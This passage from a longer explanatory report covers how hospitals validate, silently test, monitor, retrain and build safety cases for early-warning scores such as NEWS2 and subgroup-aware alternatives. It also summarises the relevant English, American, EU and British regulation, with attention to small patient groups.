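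The choice of modelling method also affects a patient's estimated risk. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model on the same 6,087 patients to detect blood clots in the leg. The models' AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 36% by logistic regression and 3% by random forest. Poor calibration explains some of these differences, though estimates also differed between well-calibrated models.

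Small groups lose the most precision because a group's own weights depend mainly on data from that group. Riley, Collins and colleagues calculated how precise a model of kidney injury in intensive care would be with and without ethnicity as an input, in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025). The table shows the average width of the 95% interval around a patient's risk.

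| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Without ethnicity, 511 training patients | 17 points | 17 points |
| With ethnicity, 795 training patients | 13 points | 35 points |

Asian patients made up about 2.5% of the data, so the model would have to learn the weight for Asian ethnicity from roughly 20 people. Adding ethnicity to the model doubled the uncertainty in these patients' predicted risks, even though the training set was larger. Part of the increase arose because the researchers assumed higher risks for non-White patients, and uncertainty intervals tend to widen as risks approach 50%. The problem was much smaller with all 20,413 available patients.

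The six-class UCLA model probably has the same weakness, with only about 70 deteriorating patients per class.

Recalibration can make predicted risks less stable if it takes scarce data away from training. Riley and Collins had 752 patients to develop a random forest and held back 300 to recalibrate it. The average difference between a patient's original and refitted risks rose from 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, mainly because fewer patients remained to train the model.

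*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a training method intended to make predictions more stable. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers show the uncertainty around each patient's estimated risk. If a patient's interval runs from 5% to 40% and the alarm threshold is 20%, the score gives little basis for deciding either way.

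### Running the score silently first

Before staff see any alarms, a hospital can run the score on live data and store the output. St. Michael's Hospital planned to test CHARTwatch this way for four months and extended the test by six months because of the pandemic. During the test, the hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin assay, so the team had to rescale the troponin results. The team also found unreliable database connections and removed medications and nurses' notes from the model, with no loss of performance.

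Old records had already revealed other problems, such as a body temperature of 700°C. To limit the effect of such errors, Pou-Prom and colleagues trimmed each measurement at its 1st and 99th percentiles. The upper limit for temperature was 38.3°C, so the model could not distinguish a mild fever from a severe one. Limits based on all patients may also discard useful information about groups whose readings are often extreme.

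The silent test gave a more realistic estimate of false alarms than validation did. The team had chosen a threshold that gave a PPV of 40% in validation, but PPV was 31% in the silent test and 27% in live use.

A silent test also records outcomes that the score's alarms have not influenced, which makes it a good time to check calibration by group. But while a silent test can reveal a broken data feed, it will rarely include enough events to show whether the score overestimates or underestimates risk in a small group. With 4,000 admissions a year, a four-month test would include only about 67 patients from a group that makes up 5% of admissions. If 4% of them deteriorated, there would be about three events.

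### Falling back to the shared score

When group information is missing or a group's results look suspicious, the software can use a shared score instead. The hospital needs to validate this fallback and choose its alarm threshold in advance. Otherwise, switching scores could cause a sudden rise or fall in alarms. The display should also show which score is in use, so that staff don't mistake a change of model for a change in the patient.

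The fallback score can also have known faults. A shared score, for example, may raise many false alarms for patients with chronic lung disease. Running the fallback score continuously alongside the main one, with only one shown to staff, would let the hospital compare them and switch without delay.

A fallback that uses the same database as the main score will not help if that database fails. CHARTwatch can use data up to three hours old if an hourly update fails, and its team prepared emails to warn staff about longer interruptions. Nurses can still calculate NEWS2 by hand when the computers are down.

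### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose a hospital has 4,000 admissions a year and the patient deteriorates in 4% of them. That is 160 events a year, but only 8 in a group that makes up 5% of admissions. The table shows roughly how long the hospital would need to have an 80% chance of noticing a fault, if it checks once and accepts a 5% chance of a false warning.

| Fault | Events needed | If it affects all patients | If it affects only the group |
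|---|---|---|---|
| True risk is twice the predicted risk | 10 predicted | 3 weeks | 15 months |
| True risk is 1.5 times the predicted risk | 32 predicted | 10 weeks | 4 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 60% to 40% | 40 observed | 3 months | 5 years |

Overall figures can hide such faults, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends checking for changes within particular patient groups, with a minimum group size set in advance on clinical grounds.

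More efficient statistics cannot make up for a lack of patients. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression that tolerates a few corrupted* (2026) describes a test that a hospital can update after each patient without storing old records. In simulations, it detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of trials after 2,000 patients. The small group would take ten years to supply that many, but the paper suggests restarting the count every month or quarter to detect recent changes.

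Hospitals can get faster warnings from data that do not depend on outcomes. If the score normally flags 12% of the group, it raises about 24 alarms a year, and the hospital would probably notice a doubling within five months. It would probably notice within a month if the share of patients with an empty group field rose from 5% to 30%. Kopanitsa also found that missing and delayed inputs were early signs of declining performance, and that calibration often worsened before ranking did.

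Checking many groups every month produces even more false warnings than testing them once before installation, and a hospital cannot limit these warnings just by copying another hospital's settings. *KAISEN* tested a monitor that adds up small deviations over time and warns when the total passes a limit. A limit tuned on one set of simulated patients did not work reliably on other sets.

Treatment also complicates monitoring, because staff try to prevent the events that the score predicts, and calibration can worsen when they succeed. If a score remains perfectly calibrated after staff begin to act on it, their actions have probably not changed outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) argues formally that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

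Monitoring only untreated patients does not solve this problem, because most of them had low predicted risks. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) also warns that trusting a model too much can delay the discovery that it has become less accurate.

A hospital can act without waiting years for proof. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the view that monitoring should limit patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as measure its performance. On this view, a sudden change in a group's alarms or missing data would justify using the shared score while someone investigates.

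### Rules for retraining

According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect worsening performance. Hospitals therefore need their own rules, preferably written before a problem arises. *AEGIS*, a system for managing medical AI that its designers tested on a sepsis model, sets such rules in advance. For example, a drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 leads to conditional approval with closer monitoring.

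If a changed assay or broken data field caused the shift, the hospital should repair the data first. If calibration is still poor, it can recalibrate the score before considering full retraining. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that recalibrates when calibration error stays above a preset limit, without changing the underlying models.

Before replacing a model, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and count how many in each group cross the alarm threshold under each version. It should also keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. For a latent-class score, the hospital must check whether the classes have changed, because "class 3" may describe different patients after retraining.

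Updating group-specific weights on Toronto's schedule would be risky because small groups would have too few deteriorations. Sixty days of data from all seven hospitals would include about 2,350 patients. A group making up 5% would have about 118 patients and, at a 4% base rate, fewer than five deteriorations. A hospital could update the shared part of its score on this schedule but should re-estimate the group weights less often, using several years of data or records pooled from other hospitals.

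## Building the safety case for a subgroup-aware score

A hospital that has validated a score and planned how to monitor it still has to decide whether to switch it on. The reasons for that decision go in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

### Claim, argument and evidence

One claim in a safety case might be that, on a particular ward, a new score catches at least as many deteriorating transplant patients as NEWS2. The evidence might be a comparison of the two scores on past patients at other hospitals. The argument is the reason that evidence supports the claim, for instance that those hospitals treat similar patients and take observations equally often. Even an accurate comparison from intensive care would show little about a ward, because intensive care staff measure vital signs continuously.

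British industry developed the safety case. Nuclear operators had to justify the safety of their plants to a regulator, and offshore oil companies had to do the same after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The idea was that the people who run a dangerous system should show why it is safe, as well as follow rules that others wrote.

Safety cases can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A useful safety case therefore states in advance what evidence would prove each claim wrong.

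### England's clinical risk standards

Health services in England use safety cases for computer systems under two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered health or care professional. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents that show compliance with DCB0129: a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report.

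The hazard log records each way the system could harm a patient, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what the organisation has done about it. A single likelihood for all patients can hide a serious risk to a small group. Suppose a hospital has 4,000 admissions a year, 80 of them transplant patients, of whom 8 deteriorate. If a new score misses an additional 10% of those 8, that averages one extra missed patient per 5,000 admissions overall, but one per 100 transplant admissions. The log should record the rate for transplant patients as well as the overall rate.

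Health and care bodies are required only to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* nevertheless describes them to developers as legally required. Parliament has created a duty to comply with information standards, in force from July 2025, and since February 2026 that duty can be extended to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

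That revision is under way. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants wanted the standards to stay mandatory but said that the standards did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after installation, and that compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether riskier products should face stricter requirements and whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. It also asked whether safety assessments should explicitly cover accessibility, and gave the accuracy of pulse oximeters across skin tones as an example of why patient groups matter. Until a new version appears, each hospital must decide whether to break its hazard log down by patient group.

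### From ward hazards to model requirements

The standards do not explain how to argue that a machine-learned model is safe. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, fills part of that gap. Developers first turn the hazards of the whole system into requirements for the model. They then collect evidence about the training data, the training process, tests on separate data and the model's behaviour once installed.

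On a ward, the hazard might be that a transplant patient with sepsis waits six hours for a doctor. One requirement for the whole system, which includes the nurses and the response team as well as the software, is that someone reviews such a patient promptly. The matching requirements for the model could be a minimum sensitivity in transplant patients and a score that still works when the record of the transplant is missing. If the model later fails a test, the developers can trace the failure to the patients it endangers.

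### The AI Clinician for sepsis

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. The system learned from past records by reinforcement learning, in which a computer looks for the decisions that earn the most reward, in this case the patient's survival for 90 days.

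Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the team could not define a safe dose for every patient. Instead, clinicians on the team described four decisions that would usually be dangerous. The team then counted how often doctors made them across 984,269 recorded decision points.

| Patient's condition | Decision treated as unsafe | Decision points with this condition | How often doctors made the unsafe decision |
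|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

In every situation except the third, the AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors had made. The difference in the third could have been due to chance. The team then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929.

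That is 12% fewer than the doctors' total, but it leaves almost 19,000 recommendations that the team had defined as hazardous. A penalty only discourages a decision, whereas a fixed rule could block it altogether, though the rule would also stop doctors receiving the recommendation for patients who need it.

Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages and may leave low pressure untreated in someone who is dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited their treatment, but acknowledge that some remained. The review *Artificial intelligence in health care* also notes growing doubt that a single blood pressure target suits everyone with sepsis. The safety requirements could therefore misjudge particular kinds of patient in the same way as a shared score, so a safety case for a subgroup-aware score has to check its own definitions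 of harm for each group.

The study shows how to turn clinical hazards into tests, but it is not a complete safety case. Festor and colleagues describe the approach as necessary but not sufficient. They did not test the retrained system at the bedside or estimate whether avoiding the four decisions would save lives. Their significance tests also treat decision points as independent, although many come from the same patients.

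### A latent-class score in place of NEWS2

In this example, the hospital with 4,000 admissions a year wants to replace NEWS2 on its general wards with a latent-class score. The developers have tested both scores on 50,000 past admissions to other hospitals, with alarm thresholds set so that each score produces the same total number of alarms. The main claim is that the change would lower the overall risk of missed deterioration without materially raising it for any group. The claim covers non-pregnant adults on wards where nurses can call for help whatever the score.

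Four hazards threaten this claim.

| Hazard | Claim | Supporting evidence | Defeating evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score misses decline in a group | In every listed group, sensitivity is at most 5 percentage points below that of NEWS2 | Results for both scores in the same patients, with an interval for the difference in each group | A group whose whole interval shows a loss of more than 5 points |
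| A group produces too many alarms | No ward gets more false alarms than under NEWS2, unless it gains at least one true alarm for every four extra false ones | A silent trial that counts alarms by group and by ward | A ward where false alarms rise and true alarms do not |
| The software puts a patient in the wrong class | No single wrong or missing entry silences an alarm for a patient with a NEWS2 of 7 or more | Tests that blank or change each entry in stored records | One silenced alarm of this kind |
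| Staff trust a low score too much | Staff call for help about low-scoring patients who worry them as often as before | A stable rate of calls made without an alarm | Fewer such calls, with no fall in deteriorations that raised no alarm |

Suppose 1,000 of the test admissions were transplant patients and 100 of them deteriorated. Both scores flagged 50 of those 100, NEWS2 alone flagged another 10, and the new score alone flagged another 16. The new score flagged 66% in total and NEWS2 flagged 60%, a difference of 6 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −4 to +16. The new score is therefore unlikely to be more than 5 points worse than NEWS2, so the claim about missed decline holds for this group.

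The 5-point margin is a value judgement, so patients and ward staff should help to set it. With 8 deteriorating transplant patients a year, the margin would allow one more missed patient every two and a half years. Even if every listed group passes, the score may fail in a group that nobody listed, or the hospital's records may undercount deterioration in patients who rarely get an intensive care bed.

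Alarm overload depends on the ward as well as the patient group, because similar patients often share a ward. A silent trial might show alarms falling from 20 to 16 a day across the hospital while rising from 4 to 7 on the respiratory ward. Nurses on that ward would have almost twice as many alarms to answer, although the hospital total fell. Even if a silent trial succeeds, staff may begin to ignore alarms after months of use.

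A latent-class score adds the hazard of assigning a patient to the wrong class. As in the earlier example, an empty transplant field can move a patient across the alarm threshold. The hospital could limit the harm with a fixed rule that raises an alarm at a NEWS2 of 7 or more, whatever the patient's class. This rule resembles the constraints that Festor and colleagues describe, which stop a system from entering an unsafe state. But it would protect only some patients, because a NEWS of 7 or more caught fewer than half of events in Portsmouth. The other patients would still depend on the class weights.

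Staff's misplaced trust in the score is the hardest hazard to test before the score goes live. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, and it gets worse when time is short. Staff may trust a low score even more if they know the software has adjusted it to the individual patient. The hospital could measure the share of urgent reviews that are for low-scoring patients before the change and investigate if it drops afterwards, but by then some patients would already have been at risk.

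No published latent-class score has enough evidence to complete this case. The UCLA model has no results by group, no independent replication and no live study. The evidence could support the smaller claim that a silent trial is safe, because staff would not see the score and so could not be overloaded by its alarms or reassured by a lack of alarms.

### The case for keeping NEWS2

If the hospital rejects the new score, its patients still face the errors of the old one, NEWS2. Assuming NEWS2 is safe because wards have used it for years would repeat the mistake of the Nimrod safety case. The hospital should assess both options for the same four hazards.

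| Hazard | Keeping NEWS2 | Switching to the latent-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed decline | At the usual thresholds, staff miss a larger share of events in surgical patients than in medical ones | The gap may narrow, but other groups may lose |
| Too many alarms | False alarms are common in patients whose stable readings are abnormal | Fewer are likely if the classes separate these patients correctly |
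| Wrong group | Staff can choose the wrong oxygen scale, a mistake they can see on the chart | An error in any admission field can change the score without anyone noticing |
| Trust in a low score | A low total can mean a wait of up to 12 hours, even for a patient in a high-risk group | Staff may assume that the software has already allowed for the patient's condition |

Familiarity is an advantage of NEWS2 that does not depend on its accuracy. Its weaknesses are well known, and staff can work around them, for example by setting an individual threshold for a patient with chronic lung disease. A nurse who moves between hospitals also knows what a score of 7 means. Staff would have to learn a new score's weaknesses by experience.

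England's clinical risk standards apply to health IT, so a hospital that scores NEWS2 on paper may never have written a safety case for it. Comparing only the documented hazards of NEWS2 and a new score would then make NEWS2 look safer than it is. The hospital also has options between keeping NEWS2 unchanged and replacing it. It could correct the NEWS2 thresholds for surgical patients, or show the new score only to the response team to help it decide whom to see first.

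### When a group is too small to test

Suppose the developers' records include 500 admissions with hypercapnic respiratory failure, and the patient deteriorated in 40 of them. The shared and subgroup-aware scores each detected 24 of the 40, including 5 that the other missed. The measured difference in detection rate is zero, but the confidence interval runs from about 15 percentage points worse to 15 points better, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claim about missed decline.

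A cautious hospital would keep NEWS2 for this group until better evidence arrived, in line with Cornelis and colleagues' suggestion, but that evidence may never arrive. Even if the two scores were equally good, researchers would need about 380 deteriorations to rule out a 5-point loss. A hospital with 40 admissions a year from this group would record about three deteriorations in that time, so it would need some 120 years. Pooling records from many hospitals could shorten the wait, but for very rare conditions even the pooled records may contain too few deteriorations. Patients in the smallest groups would then always be the last to benefit from a better score.

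Another view is that the hospital should use what it knows about other groups. Suppose the new score typically gains 6 points in larger groups, and the gain varies between groups with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the hospital assumes the small group resembles the others, combining this information with the small group's own data gives an expected gain of about 5 points and a 9% chance of any loss. The chance of losing more than 5 points is well under 1%, compared with about 26% when estimated from the group's own data alone.

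Which side is right therefore depends on whether the small group resembles the others. The assumption that it does is doubtful for hypercapnic patients, who were considered separately because their stable readings are unusual. It would be more reasonable for a group such as patients aged 80 to 84, whose readings probably resemble those of patients a few years younger.

The hospital could avoid the dispute by running both scores for the small group and raising an alarm if either crosses its threshold. In the example, this would catch 29 of the 40 deteriorating patients, and it would flag every patient NEWS2 flags. But false alarms would be at least as common as under NEWS2, in a group that already has many of them, so this option suits a group small enough that staff could handle the extra alarms. Whichever option the hospital chooses, the safety case should name the group, give its interval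 and state who accepted the remaining risk.

### American rules for urgent warnings

In the United States, software that warns staff of urgent deterioration is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision-support software only if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must use ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice.

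The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 applies these conditions to software very similar to a ward score. The software analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration and alert staff. The agency classes it as a device because repeated hourly readings count as a pattern, and a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert. A single set of routine vital signs is generally not a pattern, so a simple NEWS2 calculator might meet the first condition, but it would probably still fail the last if it raised urgent alarms.

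The FDA revised this guidance in January without first asking for public comment, and its commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, such as a tool that predicts future heart disease from blood pressure and smoking. This change does not cover a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, or one that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

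The guidance addresses patient groups mainly in its advice to developers who want their software to count as exempt. The FDA recommends that they describe the data behind the software, including relevant subgroups, sex and ethnicity, and identify any groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. Following this advice cannot make a ward alarm exempt, and the guidance does not set out the evidence that the FDA expects for devices. A hospital can still ask a vendor for the same information about data and patient groups.

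Hospitals are about to lose another source of information about their predictive tools. In 2023 the US health department required vendors of certified record systems to explain these tools so that clinicians could judge each one's fairness and safety (HHS, 2023). More than 96% of hospitals used certified software. Vendors had to disclose 31 facts about each tool, including its intended population, training data, validation and known limits, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

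In October 2026 the department's health IT office removed this requirement, along with the duty to apply risk management to the tools. The office deleted 14 of its 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed, but it still dropped what it called AI model cards. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, with some amendments following on 1 January 2027. Hospitals that want these disclosures from then on should require them in their contracts.

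### Discrimination law and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in American health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patients' care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of those characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. They had to comply by 1 May 2025.

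The rule covers AI and also tools without any software, such as triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A paper NEWS2 chart would therefore be covered, although it falls outside England's standards for health IT.

But the duty to search for tools applies unevenly to shared and subgroup-aware scores. IEWS gives points for age and sex, and the UCLA model uses both to estimate a patient's class, so a hospital using either one would have to identify it and examine its risks. NEWS2 uses none of the listed characteristics. The general ban on discrimination still applies to it, but a hospital that searched only for tools using those characteristics would miss it, even if NEWS2 misjudged older patients. A better search would start with each score's results by group.

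A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule, but the provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026) concern gender identity, not decision tools. HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's core protections remain in effect. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* pointed to changed priorities, a reorganised department and compliance resources that had disappeared from its website.

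KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a further change, which affects race in particular. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Under a new federal rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) no longer uses disparate impact, meaning unequal effects of a policy that treats everyone alike, to establish discrimination under Title VI. Most of the errors described here are of that kind, because scores that miss deterioration in Black patients do so unintentionally. The rule on decision tools remains, and hospitals have the same clinical reasons as before to look for unintended racial gaps, but HHS now has less basis for acting against them.

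### European and British rules

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs this assessment under European device law, so a machine-learned ward score would normally count as high-risk. A points chart with fixed, human-written rules might not count as AI under the Act.

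The Act's duties match several parts of the worked case. Developers must manage risks throughout the product's life and use data that adequately represent the people the system will be used on. They must check those data for biases and, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for specific groups. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They must also design the system to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias.

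These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as their start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current text before planning around either date. European device law already applies.

In Great Britain, software that calculates a patient's risk to guide treatment is usually a medical device under regulations from 2002. These put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare that their own products comply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

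The British device regulations do not specifically require manufacturers to report a score's accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity. The Equality Act 2010 partly fills this gap by requiring NHS hospitals to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, which include age, race, sex, disability and pregnancy. This duty applies whether a hospital keeps NEWS2 or replaces it.

### Checking the studies behind the case

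A safety case depends on the quality of the studies it cites, and two checklists help a hospital judge that quality. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. Several items concern patient groups. Researchers should describe known health inequalities, explain any steps they took to make the model fair, and report its performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals.

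TRIPOD+AI measures how completely researchers describe a study. A badly designed study can still meet every item if the researchers describe it honestly. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for judging the design itself. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. An assessor also decides whether the study applies to the intended use, because a test on intensive care patients might have a low risk of bias but little relevance to a general ward.

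The checklists are most useful to the imagined hospital before it builds the argument. TRIPOD+AI would immediately reveal that the UCLA paper lacks calibration and subgroup results, and PROBAST+AI would flag the small number of transfers in its test data. Neither checklist covers how staff respond to a score, so a model could do well on both and still overload a respiratory ward with alarms.
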